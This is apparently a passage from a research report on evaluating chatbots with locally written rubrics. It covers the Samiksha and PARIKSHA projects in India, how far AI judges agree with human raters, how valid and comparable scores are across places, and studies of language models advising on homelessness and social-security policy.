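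The same participants also wrote and rated criteria, which *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents as rubrics for 986 questions. The full version keeps conflicting criteria, while the core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible with each other. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

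One question was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants' criteria called for a neutral, culturally respectful answer without moral commentary. Another criterion required the model to point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. The core version requires neutrality and reduces the other concern to "Mention how polygyny affects gender equality". A response could meet that criterion with one vague sentence about equality, without naming any drawback. The study also reserved no role for women in rural Senegal, who have the most at stake in how people describe their marriages.

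Even the full version can hide a conflict once someone turns it into a score. Each criterion counts in proportion to its average rating, from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If half the raters give a criterion 10 and the other half give it −10, the average is 0 and the criterion has no effect on the score, just like one that nobody cares about. Evaluators have to look at the individual ratings to see where people disagree.

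In a follow-up study, both versions matched the crowd's combined ranking of new replies in about three quarters of comparisons. Hitzig and colleagues take this as a sign that the core version keeps most of the useful information. But the combined ranking is also an average, so matching it can't show what a minority lost when the conflicting criteria were removed.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public input of this kind as something the company is still investing in. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) includes among its unsolved questions how to protect minority values and how to choose a constitution's principles when a society disagrees about them.

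### Majorities, states and human rights

Local criteria can harm local people by giving a majority or a state a new way to impose its values. If most people in a village think a wife should put up with some violence to keep the family together, a rubric based on the majority view would reward a chatbot for telling her so. If the Indian government had written a rubric for family-planning advice in 1976, it could have rewarded replies that pushed people towards sterilisation.

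Treating a country as one community makes it more likely that minorities will be overlooked. A participant from Myanmar in Kiden and colleagues' workshops had tried almost every AI platform without getting an accurate picture of the culture of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority there. A small panel chosen to represent Myanmar's population could easily have no Rohingya member. Kiden and colleagues accept that their study also equates cultures with countries.

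Setting a minimum score for each group partly solves this, but it protects only the groups that the evaluator scores separately, and a group's average can hide low scores from its least powerful members. If the evaluator treats the village as one group and most villagers approve of the advice to endure violence, the chatbot will score well there.

A human-rights minimum sets conditions that every reply must meet, however highly people score it. For example, a chatbot must tell a person in danger how to get help, and must never tell anyone to endure violence or push anyone into an operation. Local people can decide the rest, such as whether the reply mentions a counsellor or a court first.

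There are precedents for using human rights as a minimum. Anthropic's own constitution in the 2023 experiment drew partly on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and experts checked the STELA rules against human rights. The American public's constitution also included principles against torture, slavery and cruelty, and principles supporting respect for human rights. This is some evidence that the minimum has popular support, although all the participants were American and seven of the 21 statements the team supplied to start the discussion were based on Anthropic's principles.

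But people disagree about what belongs in the minimum. In 1947, while the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the board of the American Anthropological Association warned against a statement based only on Western values. Eight countries, including Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the Soviet Union, abstained when the General Assembly adopted the declaration in 1948. A relativist goes further and holds that no moral standard is valid outside the culture that accepts it. On that view, a human-rights minimum is just another set of local criteria, backed by people with more power.

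Relativism is a poor defence of the village rubric, though. The woman who wants the violence to stop belongs to the village's culture as much as her neighbours do, so deferring to "the culture" means taking one side of a disagreement within it. A relativist who insists that outsiders must respect every culture's standards also applies that rule to everyone. The anthropologists' association itself adopted a declaration supporting human rights in 1999.

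These arguments counter the claim that no minimum can be justified, but they don't show which rights the minimum should include. People who accept the Universal Declaration can still disagree about the Senegal question, because the Declaration protects both equal rights in marriage and freedom of religion. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues note that some preferences conflict with other people's interests, which makes it unclear which preferences should count as legitimate feedback.

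A minimum can also come from a country's own law. India's Parliament passed the domestic violence law, and its Supreme Court ruled that sterilisation requires informed consent, so a woman whose neighbours disagree with her can appeal to Indian law. Appealing to national law wouldn't have helped people in 1976, when the government itself was coercing them, so an evaluator can't rely on national law alone.

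The minimum should probably be short and concrete, because each extra condition takes a decision away from local people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends reporting what a safety rule forbids, who set it, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. In the village, the chatbot would have to give the woman a safe way to get help even if most of her neighbours objected. The evaluator should record their objection and explain why it didn't change the criterion.

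## Scoring with local criteria at scale and comparing places

An evaluator who has settled the criteria for one village can mark a chatbot's replies by hand, but testing a model across India takes thousands of questions in many languages and people to mark the answers. Samiksha, the evaluation project that CIP helped build, tries to work at that scale and still involve local people. Civil society groups advise, paid workers from the communities write questions and rate the answers, and experts check the ratings.

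### How Samiksha gathers its questions

The pilot ran from June to August 2025 and covered health. CIP ran it with Microsoft Research India and Karya, an organisation that pays people in poor and rural communities to produce data for AI. According to *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, the team first planned to ask civil society groups for sample questions with model answers. The five groups that took part were willing to help but only had time for a few hour-long sessions, so the team switched to loosely structured interviews.

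The groups didn't always agree. One favoured reassuring replies, even slightly optimistic ones, while another wanted complete facts with references. They had also noticed that community health workers liked short answers, whereas patients and carers preferred longer ones.

The team drew eight topics from the interviews, such as maternal health and care for older relatives, and wrote example questions for each. Fifteen workers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, then wrote 810 questions they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. One asked whether eating papaya leaves helps against dengue. Another, which translating an American medical exam would not have produced, asked what a family should do when older women at home say a baby should be breastfed immediately after birth but hospital doctors prevent it.

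Collecting questions this way introduces biases. After reading an example about snakebite, several workers wrote about rat bites. The workers' questions also tended to be less urgent than those people ask chatbots in practice. The workers were between 19 and 36, all used chatbots regularly, and all but one had studied beyond high school, so they had to imagine what an older villager without a smartphone would ask. The team also adapted 260 real questions from a chatbot's logs into each language, but left them out of the evaluation because many made little sense outside the original conversation.

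Bhat, Hamna and colleagues describe the expanded project in *Samiksha*. It had 23,785 questions in 11 languages, including Indian English, on health, law, finance and education, with about 150,000 human assessments. CIP reports more than 25,000 questions, six domains and over 100,000 manual evaluations. The figures may differ because they count different stages of the work. Detailed results exist for the four domains in *Samiksha*.

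### General criteria for local questions

The civil society groups wanted a chatbot to ask for missing details first, to reassure people without prescribing treatment, and to take into account that users live in families. Little of this reached the pilot's rubric. Each test was a single question and a single answer, so the team reduced the advice to four criteria that people without medical training could apply: clarity, relevance, accuracy, and completeness without padding. These criteria are not specific to any place. A chatbot that began by asking for missing details, as the groups wanted, might lose marks for completeness.

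The pilot's questions were much more local than its criteria, and the full version narrowed this gap. Raters had found accuracy hard to judge, so the team asked them instead whether they would trust the answer completely, trust it after checking, or want an expert to check it. The team also added a criterion for local knowledge, alongside two that count faults in content and language. Each criterion gives a score from 1 to 3, and the overall score is the average.

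Even the new local criterion contains no local facts. Raters mark whether an answer shows no, partial or complete understanding of "my local context", without writing down the facts they rely on. A farmer in Tamil Nadu and a student in Assam can therefore use the same wording. But nobody can check a mark without asking the rater, and two raters may have different things in mind. Raters did record a spoken explanation for this criterion, and an evaluator could turn those recordings into explicit local criteria.

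Bhat and colleagues read a sample of answers with low or disputed scores and found that some answers to Bengali questions were meant for Bangladesh. An answer about paying an electricity bill online named the Bangladeshi payment services bKash and Nagad, and one about paid leave for training relied on Bangladeshi labour law. Nobody had told the models where the users lived, so a fair criterion would require a model to ask, or to state which country its answer applies to.

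The last stage is expert validation. CIP reports that experts reviewed a representative sample of the community's ratings and that the two groups' judgements aligned. Bhat and colleagues describe a smaller exercise, in which 11 experts from six civil society groups rated and discussed a few replies in online workshops on health, education and finance. They don't report how often experts and community raters agreed, so the strength of the alignment is unknown. No workshop covered law, although the legal questions include one about a woman whose husband abuses her.

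The workshops were more useful as a source of new criteria. Health experts didn't want a chatbot to suggest yoga or home remedies alongside advice to seek medical help for an urgent problem, because a frightened person may choose the remedy and delay seeking help. An organisation from Nagaland, in the north-east, objected that models recommended digital and AI courses when young people there generally hope to move to a bigger city and train in beauty and spa work. Finance experts said many answers assumed access to a bank, while most people in the communities they work with borrow informally. Each objection could become a yes-or-no item for a particular place or subject. In CIP's description of the process, however, experts join after the community has rated the answers, so their objections can improve only the next round.

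### Ratings and comparisons give different winners

Besides rating single answers, people chose between pairs of answers to the same question. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, ranked last of 14 models when people rated answers one at a time, but second when they compared them.

Bhat and colleagues highlight a different contrast, which they call the "GPT-5 paradox". AI judges rated GPT-5 highest, but people who rated answers one at a time did not. They suspect that the judges favour something about GPT-5's style. That may be right, but people who compared answers side by side liked GPT-5 almost as much as the judges did, so part of the paradox must come from how the team asked people for their opinions.

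One possible explanation is the scoring rule, which gives an answer 2 if its content has one fault and 1 if it has two or more. GPT-5's answers were long and full of jargon, so they could easily have several faults, but a long answer may still be more useful than the shorter one it is compared with. Users normally see only one answer, which is a reason to prefer single ratings, but a ministry choosing between two products needs the comparison. It should also know that raters called both answers bad in 23.8% of comparisons and both good in only 0.6%, so the winner was often only the less bad answer.

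### Where AI judges fail on local material

Even 150,000 human assessments can't cover every new model, so developers also use AI judges. Bhat and colleagues ran four, which made more than a million assessments using the same rubric as the human raters but no information about the place. The researchers accept that a judge without this information can't meaningfully assess local relevance, yet the judges gave local knowledge an average of 2.72 out of 3, their highest mark for any criterion.

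*UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) reused only part of Samiksha's process. The project built a large set of AI-written training examples in 13 Indian languages, then collected new questions by Samiksha's method to test models trained on those examples. But GPT-4o, rather than people from the communities, decided all 91,982 comparisons between models. One of the team's own models came first, winning 71% of its comparisons. The replication, by a team that shares some researchers with Samiksha, therefore supports Samiksha's way of collecting questions but doesn't test its community ratings.

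Chitale and colleagues had reason to doubt GPT-4o as a judge from their own evidence. In a separate check of the training data, native speakers and GPT-4o rated the same examples in five languages. They agreed on 96% to 98% of marks for toxicity, but on only 45% to 60% for qualities such as fluency. The high agreement on toxicity is weak evidence for GPT-4o's judgment because almost none of the examples were toxic, so a judge that never found any toxicity would have scored about as well. The team leaves human evaluation of the comparisons to future work.

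Researchers have known about this weakness since at least 2024. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected 90,000 human and 30,000 AI evaluations of 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions per language, half of them about culture. One Kannada question asked why film stars become prominent in politics in neighbouring states but not in Karnataka. Three people and GPT-4 marked each answer.

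When people compared two answers, their agreement with each other was 0.54 after adjusting for chance, and GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.49. For single answers, the figures were 0.49 and 0.31. GPT-4's agreement with people was lowest, at 0.24, on single answers to cultural questions, though people agreed with each other on these almost as much as on the other questions. When people thought both answers contained invented facts, GPT-4 picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people.

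GPT-4 ranked whole models more reliably. For a random pair of models, GPT-4's comparisons and people's would give the same order about 88% of the time, compared with about 64% in Samiksha and 50% by chance. The 2024 models were easier to rank because they ranged from very weak to very good, while Samiksha's 14 human-rated models all scored within a quarter of a point of each other. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that AI judges got worse.

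The most thorough recent test, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), reuses data from both projects to examine whether evaluators can trust AI judges that agree with each other. Judges may agree because they recognise quality or because they share a blind spot, and the level of agreement looks the same either way. The team therefore compared three correlations on the PARIKSHA answers: between two people's scores, between two judges' scores, and between a judge's scores and a person's. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

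| Criterion | Two people | Two AI judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer do what the question required? | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Is the language acceptable? | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Does it contain invented facts? | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

On language and invented facts, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but they agreed much less with people. On the first criterion, which has specific requirements to check, they came close to human agreement.

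Averaging several judges' scores cancels their separate mistakes but not the ones they share, so adding judges helps only up to a point. For language, a single judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.25 with the average of two people's scores. An average of five judges reached 0.38, and the trend suggests a limit of about 0.40 for any number of similar judges. One more person's scores reached 0.43, slightly above the estimated limit for a whole panel of judges.

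This study has limits too. Only one of its criteria counts as checkable, and Mukherjee and colleagues class invented facts as subjective, although whether a fact is true isn't a matter of taste. The five judges in the table include some old models. Mukherjee and colleagues tested newer judges on the Samiksha health data, but even GPT-5.5's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's scores. That data doesn't identify individual raters, so nobody can tell how much of the mismatch comes from raters disagreeing.

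AI judges do much better when they assess something plainly visible in the text. In *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o labelled replies in South Asian languages as safe, unsafe or refused, and its chance-adjusted agreement with human labels was about 0.64. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used Gemma 4, a newer open model, to mark whether a chatbot had refused a request. Native speakers of five Indian languages agreed with it almost perfectly except in Telugu, where the reviewer rejected 68 of 320 labels. Yet Mukherjee and colleagues found almost no gap between judges and people in Telugu. So a judge that works for one task in a language may not work for another.

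Many evaluators don't check their LLM judge against human judgments. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists work from 2025 that used a GPT-4o judge without this check, on the grounds of leading models' general language ability, including in Nepali.

### Giving the judge precedents

A judge that lacks local knowledge might do better with examples of how local people have rated similar answers. Bhat and colleagues gave two of their judges examples from the same language and domain, using only answers on which two raters had agreed. The new rankings moved closer to people's single ratings, and GPT-5 fell from first place to sixth. Because the examples included no disagreements, a judge couldn't learn from them where opinion in a community is divided.

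Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *DA-RAC*, choose fresh examples for each case, a little as a lawyer looks for precedents. The method needs a pool of past cases in which people have marked which of two answers is better. For a new case, it works as follows:

1. A program measures how far the new question is from each past question, combining the difference in meaning with the difference in logical structure, such as whether the question turns on a condition.
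2. It picks the five closest cases and gives each a weight that shrinks with distance.
3. The AI judge sees these cases, closest first, with the answers that people preferred, and then decides the new case.
4. The program checks whether an unaided judge usually got the neighbouring cases right. If the record is mixed, a person should review the decision.

The distance is α × (difference in meaning) + (1 − α) × (difference in structure), where α sets the balance between the two. Each weight is proportional to e^(−λ × distance), so a larger λ shifts more of the weight to the nearest cases. With λ = 1, a case at distance 0.2 gets about 1.5 times the weight of a case at 0.6.

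On 50 test items, GPT-4o mini was right 70% of the time without examples, 52% with random examples and 91% with DA-RAC's examples. For the more capable GPT-5.1, the figures were 73%, 76% and 85%. Wu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant examples mislead judges, but only GPT-4o mini did worse with random examples than with none. With a fixed set of varied examples, GPT-5.1 was right 81% of the time, and the difference between that and DA-RAC's 85% was not statistically significant.

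The test also has a serious flaw, because the answer that people preferred always has the same label in the dataset. A judge that always gave that label would score 100%. The precedents carry the same label, so a judge could also do well by copying them. Other ways of choosing examples allowed the same copying but did worse, so copying probably isn't the whole explanation. The results also don't show that the warning signal works. The judge was right on 92% of the cases that the method marked as ambiguous, about as often as on the main test.

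None of the test material was local. Wu and colleagues propose that communities curate their own pools of precedents, such as good and bad labels for a local museum, but they haven't built one. The idea suits local criteria because a precedent can capture a judgement that people find hard to put into words. Some participants, for example, could only say that a picture had a certain "vibe". The main danger is that the program searches for similar questions without considering place. A Bengali question about electricity bills reads much the same in Kolkata and Dhaka, so the judge could receive Bangladeshi precedents for an Indian user. Wu and colleagues recommend adding details such as the community and the audience to the search. Someone would also have to check whose judgements fill the pool, because a judge that follows local precedents will also follow the prejudices in them.

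### What would show that a local rubric works

Agreement between a judge and a rater shows only that they give similar marks, and both could be measuring the wrong thing. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach adapted a fuller list of evidence from the social sciences. It starts with reliability, meaning that repeated measurements give similar results, and adds seven kinds of validity. Applied to Samiksha, the list looks like this:

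| Evidence | Question for a local rubric | What Samiksha offers so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Would a second rater give the same mark? | Two sets of human ratings gave the same top three models |
| Face validity | Do the criteria look sensible to people who know the subject? | Civil society groups helped to shape them |
| Content validity | Do they cover what matters and nothing else? | Experts named several things that are missing |
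| Convergent validity | Do the scores match another measure of the same quality? | Ratings and comparisons disagree about GPT-5 |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores stay distinct from those for other qualities? | AI judges' marks for trust closely follow their marks for language |
| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict a related outcome? | Left to studies of real use |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores behave as the idea behind them implies? | Some poorly rated Bengali answers were about the wrong country |
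| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on the scores? | Left to studies of real use |

The trust and language scores match, so the judge may be giving high trust scores to whatever is well written. If so, the trust score adds almost nothing, and the judge will reward a fluent answer that sends someone to an office that doesn't exist.

An evaluator can test whether a rubric captures local knowledge, with little effort, by damaging good answers on purpose. For example, they can take an answer that local raters approved and replace the Indian payment service with a Bangladeshi one, changing nothing else. The score should fall. They can also add the names of a few local towns and festivals to a useless answer, which shouldn't raise its score. An evaluator would learn more about a local rubric from a few dozen such pairs than from another thousand ordinary answers, and could use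 the same pairs to test an AI judge.

Predictive evidence is harder to get because it requires finding out what users did next. It is also what a health ministry most needs, since a rubric can satisfy experts and raters and still give high scores to answers that nobody follows. How much evidence is enough depends on the decision. A developer looking for faults to fix can work with a rough rubric, but a government choosing one system for a whole state should want evidence for most of the table.

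### Why scores from different places don't belong in one ranking

Suppose a chatbot scores 80% on one district's local rubric and 60% on another's. Even if each rubric is valid in its own district, these scores don't show that the chatbot serves the first district better.

The number of criteria alone can produce such a gap. If an answer must meet every criterion to pass, and it meets each one independently with probability p, the share of answers that pass a rubric with n criteria is pⁿ. When p is 90%, 59% of answers pass with five criteria (0.9⁵) and 35% pass with ten. The chatbot meets each criterion equally often in both districts, but the district that described its needs in more detail, with more criteria, has a lower pass rate. For 59% of its answers to pass with ten criteria, the chatbot would have to meet each one about 95% of the time.

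Real criteria are rarely independent, so an evaluator can't correct for rubric length with a formula unless they know how the failures overlap. For example, if 90% of answers pass each criterion and the same answers fail every one, a five-criterion rubric and a ten-criterion rubric both pass 90% of answers. If no answer fails more than one criterion, the shorter rubric passes 50% and the longer one passes none.

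Reporting the average share of criteria met removes the effect of length, since both districts would then score 90%. But an average can hide a dangerous failure, so it is safer to make the essential criteria separate pass-or-fail conditions and average only the rest.

In Samiksha, workers also wrote each language's questions separately, and different people rated the answers in each language. Human raters gave Hindi answers an average of 2.65 and Indian English answers 2.61. This could mean the models write better Hindi than English, which would be surprising, or that the Hindi questions were easier or the Hindi raters more generous. The AI judges scored English higher, at 2.74 to 2.60, but they may be less able to notice faults in Hindi.

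Comparisons between pairs of answers have a more basic problem. Samiksha turns them into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Only the difference between models' Elo ratings matters, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would change nothing. If model A beats model B three times out of four in two languages, it will be about 191 points ahead in both, even if both models are excellent in one language and very poor in the other. Assamese had the highest Elo ratings overall in Samiksha, although Bhat and colleagues report that many models did poorly in it. High ratings there don't show whether an Assamese speaker gets good advice.

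Some comparisons are still valid. An evaluator can rank several systems within one place because they all faced the same questions, criteria and raters. The evaluator can also track one system over time in that place, as long as the rubric stays the same or someone rescores the old answers after a change.

### A shared core with local modules

A national agency or a developer still needs to see where a system is failing. One option is to divide the rubric into a core that every place uses, with identical wording and scoring, and a module that each place adds. The core might require that a reply answers the question, is easy to understand, contains no invented facts and tells a person in danger how to get help. A module for Nagaland could cover the careers that young people there want, and one for West Bengal could require replies to refer to Indian payment services and Indian law.

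Samiksha's four general criteria could serve as a first core, and the experts' objections could become the first modules. A report could then show the core scores from different places side by side, with a note on how the questions and raters differed. It would show each module's score only for its own place, next to the minimum that people there had set. A developer could still count the places where the system meets the local standard. "Seven districts out of ten" is a fair summary as long as readers remember that the ten standards differ.

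Core scores may not be comparable between places even when the criteria are worded identically. The criterion "Tells a person in danger how to get help" is easy to meet where everybody can call a national helpline, and much harder to meet where the nearest help is a day's journey away. Sometimes a different indicator measures the same thing better, so researchers who faced this difficulty in the United States counted campaign work instead of party membership.

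An evaluator can check whether raters in two places are equally strict by asking both groups to mark the same replies. If one group gives lower marks throughout, its raters may be stricter, or the replies may be worse for people there. The raters' spoken explanations would help the evaluator tell which. The best test of strictness uses replies about something that works the same way in both places.

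The larger risk is that only the core will count. Its scores fit in one table, so developers will probably train their models to improve them, and a system could rank high in the table while failing every module. An agency can prevent this by publishing core scores only alongside module results, and by approving a system for a district only if it meets that district's minimum.

The central team could build the core from criteria that recur across the modules. For example, several groups independently told Samiksha's researchers that a chatbot should ask for missing details before it gives advice. That criterion is a good candidate for the core, provided the test allows a conversation of more than one turn. If the team writes the core alone, the result will probably resemble the pilot's four criteria, which were uncontroversial but missed most of what the civil society groups had asked for.

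## Judging AI policy advice for a particular place

A chatbot could meet a district's criteria for answering residents and still give that district's officials poor advice. Residents usually ask what they can do under existing rules and services, while officials ask which rules or services to change, a question that may have several defensible answers. PolicyBench and similar tests check whether a model knows and understands existing policies, not whether it can recommend a new one. Researchers have mostly judged models' recommendations by comparing them with those of local experts.

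### Homelessness policy in four cities

*What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for homelessness. Most of the research team works at a United Nations University institute in Macau. Their benchmark has 170 scenarios, with 40 each for Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, Indiana, and ten "universal" ones that name no city. In each scenario, a non-profit organisation has to choose between four policies.

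In one of the Barcelona scenarios, the city has €24 million of European recovery money for urgent housing. The non-profit can recommend 92 container flats on city land, permanent flats in neighbouring towns, 600 rent vouchers with job coaching, or a land trust with 50 cooperative flats that would preserve the site's gardens.

Each policy has tags that show which of ten "central capabilities" it would restore. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up this list of what people must be able to do or be in order to live with dignity. It includes life, bodily health, bodily integrity (such as safety from assault), practical reason (planning one's own life) and affiliation (living with others as an equal). The tags let researchers see what kind of benefit a model's choices favour.

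The team wrote one Barcelona scenario by hand with local experts. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, generated the others, and researchers and experts reviewed them. Two experts from each of Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend, all scholars who work in or with local non-profits, then ranked the policies in ten of their own city's scenarios. There were no expert rankings for Macau.

The table compares GPT-4.1's choices with theirs. The study measures agreement between whole rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. This report converts tau to the share of policy pairs that both rankers put in the same order, which is (tau + 1) ÷ 2.

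| City | Same first choice: GPT-4.1 and an expert | Same first choice: the two experts | Pairs in the same order: GPT-4.1 and an expert | Pairs in the same order: the two experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% | 66% | 62% |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% | 64% | 75% |
| South Bend | 50% | 20% | 61% | 59% |

On the universal scenarios, experts from different cities made the same first choice 33% of the time on average. Le Coz and colleagues take this as a sign that local context matters. They may be right, but the two South Bend experts agreed even less often about their own city.

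### How much ten scenarios can show

Ten scenarios are too few to reliably distinguish 50% agreement with an expert's first choice from the 25% expected if a model chose at random. If a model and an expert agree on five of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 19% to 81%, which includes 25%. A model choosing at random would match the expert on at least five scenarios about 8% of the time.

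Across the cities combined, the percentages imply that GPT-4.1 matched an expert in 31 of 60 comparisons, while chance would produce about 15. The comparisons overlap because two experts ranked each scenario, but GPT-4.1 still agreed with the experts more often than luck can explain. There are too few comparisons to tell whether it did better in one city than another. Even if the experts had ranked all 40 of their city's scenarios, a result of 50% would have had an interval of about 34% to 66%.

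The same caution applies to the universal scenarios. GPT-4.1 matched the South Bend expert six times out of ten, the Barcelona expert four times and the Johannesburg expert twice. Le Coz and colleagues hypothesize that American material in the training data might explain this. A gap this size could easily be due to chance, or to one expert's outlook rather than a city's.

The study also had no outsiders rank a city's local scenarios. If Barcelona's experts agreed with Johannesburg's as often as GPT-4.1 did, the model's agreement would probably come from general knowledge about homelessness rather than knowledge of Johannesburg.

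Another limitation is that GPT-4.1 wrote most of the policies it later chose between. Le Coz and colleagues argue that this isn't circular, because choosing a policy is a different task from writing one. The model also had no answer key to remember, but a fixed list can't show whether a model would have thought of the right policy itself. The instructions allowed plausible fictional events, so a model invented some of the local detail about Johannesburg. All the scenarios are in English, and the six models tested are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models would choose.

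### What agreement means when experts disagree

Le Coz and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 "outperformed" the agreement between the South Bend experts, 50% to 20%. This is easier than it sounds. If two experts make the same first choice in a share *a* of scenarios, an adviser who always copies one of them will match that expert every time and the other in a share *a*. The average is:

(1 + a) ÷ 2

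The highest score any adviser can get is 60% in South Bend and 75% in the other two cities. An adviser can therefore score higher than the experts' rate of agreement with each other just by agreeing with one of them. As the experts disagree more, this becomes easier, and their choices become less useful for judging which advice is good.

Like the helpline counsellors, experts can disagree about facts or about values, and a single percentage mixes the two, so an evaluator should also ask the experts for their reasons. Where they disagree about values, a good adviser should set out the choice rather than hide it behind one recommendation.

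Rankings can also show how often a model recommends a policy that every local expert put last. Experts who can't agree on the best policy may still agree on the worst, and an official probably has more to lose from terrible advice than from second-best advice.

The models' answers were much more alike than the experts' were. Apart from the small Granite 3.1 8B, pairs of models chose the same policy about 70% to 80% of the time and gave similar reasons, while pairs of experts in South Bend usually chose different policies. An official who asks a second chatbot for another opinion may therefore get the same advice again.

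### Safety, belonging and the name of the city

The experts' first choices tended to be policies that restored practical reason or affiliation, such as skills training and peer support. GPT-4.1 more often chose policies that protected life, health and bodily integrity. Le Coz and colleagues worry that models neglect ostracism. The experts took it into account, for example when considering ethnicity in South Africa and religious minorities in South Bend.

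Their example is a South Bend scenario about people who live in vehicles. The expert chose grants to help them move into stable rooms, while GPT-4.1 chose a monitored car park. GPT-4.1's choice shows a preference for quick protection over a lasting solution more clearly than a preference for safety over belonging, since a stable room also protects people's health. The tags are also uncertain evidence because GPT-4.1 assigned them itself, as instructed, when it wrote the policies.

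Putting safety first can be the right choice. In a freezing week, a safe place to park tonight may help more than a grant that arrives in spring. It would be unfair to mark a model down whenever it chose safety, but an evaluator can require it to explain the tradeoff.

To test whether a reminder about the location would help, the team also ran the Johannesburg scenarios on four other models, telling them that the decision was set in Johannesburg, South Africa, and asking them to take this into account. The models then matched the city's primary expert more often, even on scenarios that already contained local detail.

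This is encouraging because the reminder takes almost no effort to add. But the result comes from one expert and ten local scenarios, and a closer match doesn't show that the models used any particular fact about Johannesburg. An evaluator could test this by changing one fact. For example, an empty building could belong to the city in one version of a scenario and to a private company in the other. If a model recommends converting the city's building at once, its recommendation for the private building should be different, or at least add the step of buying or leasing it.

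### A simulated Barcelona

Matching an expert doesn't show that a policy works, so Le Coz and colleagues also tested policies in an agent-based model, a program in which simulated people follow simple rules. The model simulated 80 agents over two months in Barcelona. Every simulated hour, each agent chose the action that best met its needs, according to a table of 14 needs and 11 actions.

The team simulated each policy by giving its description to DeepSeek-R1, a language model made in China, which then adjusted a few numbers in the table by up to about 0.03. They did this for three scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the expert disagreed, and compared ten runs with each policy against ten runs without it.

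GPT-4.1's policies did slightly better overall than the expert policies. The largest gap was in the first scenario, where GPT-4.1's policy raised satisfaction with belonging by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the expert's lowered it by 0.036. In another scenario, the two policies' effects differed by no more than 0.003 on any group of needs.

The table gives strong reasons to doubt these results. The 11 actions don't include moving into a home. Only sleeping on the street satisfies the need for sleep, and no action satisfies the need for family. Begging helps an agent's status as much as education does. Even before any policy, the homeless agents averaged 0.96 out of 1 for safety and 0.94 for self-esteem. "Safety" in this model means clothing, money, work and education, so the simulation didn't test the physical protection that GPT-4.1 favoured.

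DeepSeek-R1's instructions also required it to identify the needs that a policy improves and make at least two changes, so almost any policy would look helpful in some way. A plan for permanent flats and a plan for containers differ only in which numbers a language model adjusted, so the results can't show which would be better for Barcelona. Someone who has slept rough there could probably have found most of the table's faults by reading it.

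### Deciding who gets help first

Officials may also want advice about which people to help. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues tested whether language models could rank homeless households in St. Louis by need in *Street-Level AI*. US homelessness services generally put the most vulnerable people first, whereas medical triage often favours those who would benefit most. An adviser therefore needs to know which rule a service uses before ranking anyone.

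The team used confidential questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. To protect respondents' privacy, the team ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, on its own computers. Each model compared pairs of households, and a program combined the results into a ranking.

The researchers repeated the process to see whether a model would produce the same ranking twice. The correlation between its two rankings was only between 0.03 and 0.48. Each run compared only about 40% of the possible pairs, but every household was still compared well over 100 times, so the sampling probably explains little of the difference. Rerunning the process could by itself have moved a household far up or down the list.

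The models' rankings also had almost no relationship to the official vulnerability scores, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22, and they did not predict well who later received intensive housing help. But the official scores predicted this only moderately for single adults and barely at all for families and young people. Pokharel and colleagues point out that caseworkers' decisions also depend on what housing is available at the time. So those past decisions aren't a fully reliable standard for judging the models either.

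The team tested larger models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, on only ten public pairs of households. These models mostly gave the same answer when the team repeated a question. But without estimates of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, they tended to favour the higher-risk household in some pairs and the lower-risk one in others. These models are old too, and the study doesn't show that a large model would produce unstable rankings. An agency can easily check whether a model's rankings are stable by running the same cases several times.

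Unanswered questions also influenced the small models' rankings of families and young people. Someone who distrusts the service may leave a question about drugs or abuse blank. If a model treats the blank as evidence about need, that person's place in the queue will depend partly on how much they trusted the interviewer.

### Proposals for Chinese social security

Proposing a policy is harder than choosing one from a list. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) took ten papers from a leading Chinese journal on social security and removed their recommendations. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 read the rest of each paper and wrote new recommendations. Three experts then ranked these alongside the originals without knowing who had written which.

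DeepSeek-R1 came first for nine of the ten papers, and GPT-4o came last for nine. The human authors came first for one paper, last for one, and second for the other eight.

The experts' comments explain much of this. DeepSeek-R1's proposals covered more aspects of a problem and gave more specific measures and targets. For delivery riders without full social insurance, it suggested lower pension contributions for those on low incomes, fines for platforms that evade payments, and self-service terminals at delivery stations. But the human authors did better on cost, likely resistance and risk. GPT-4o's proposals were often vague. In one case, it recommended more care services for disabled older people without addressing China's shortage of 3 million care workers.

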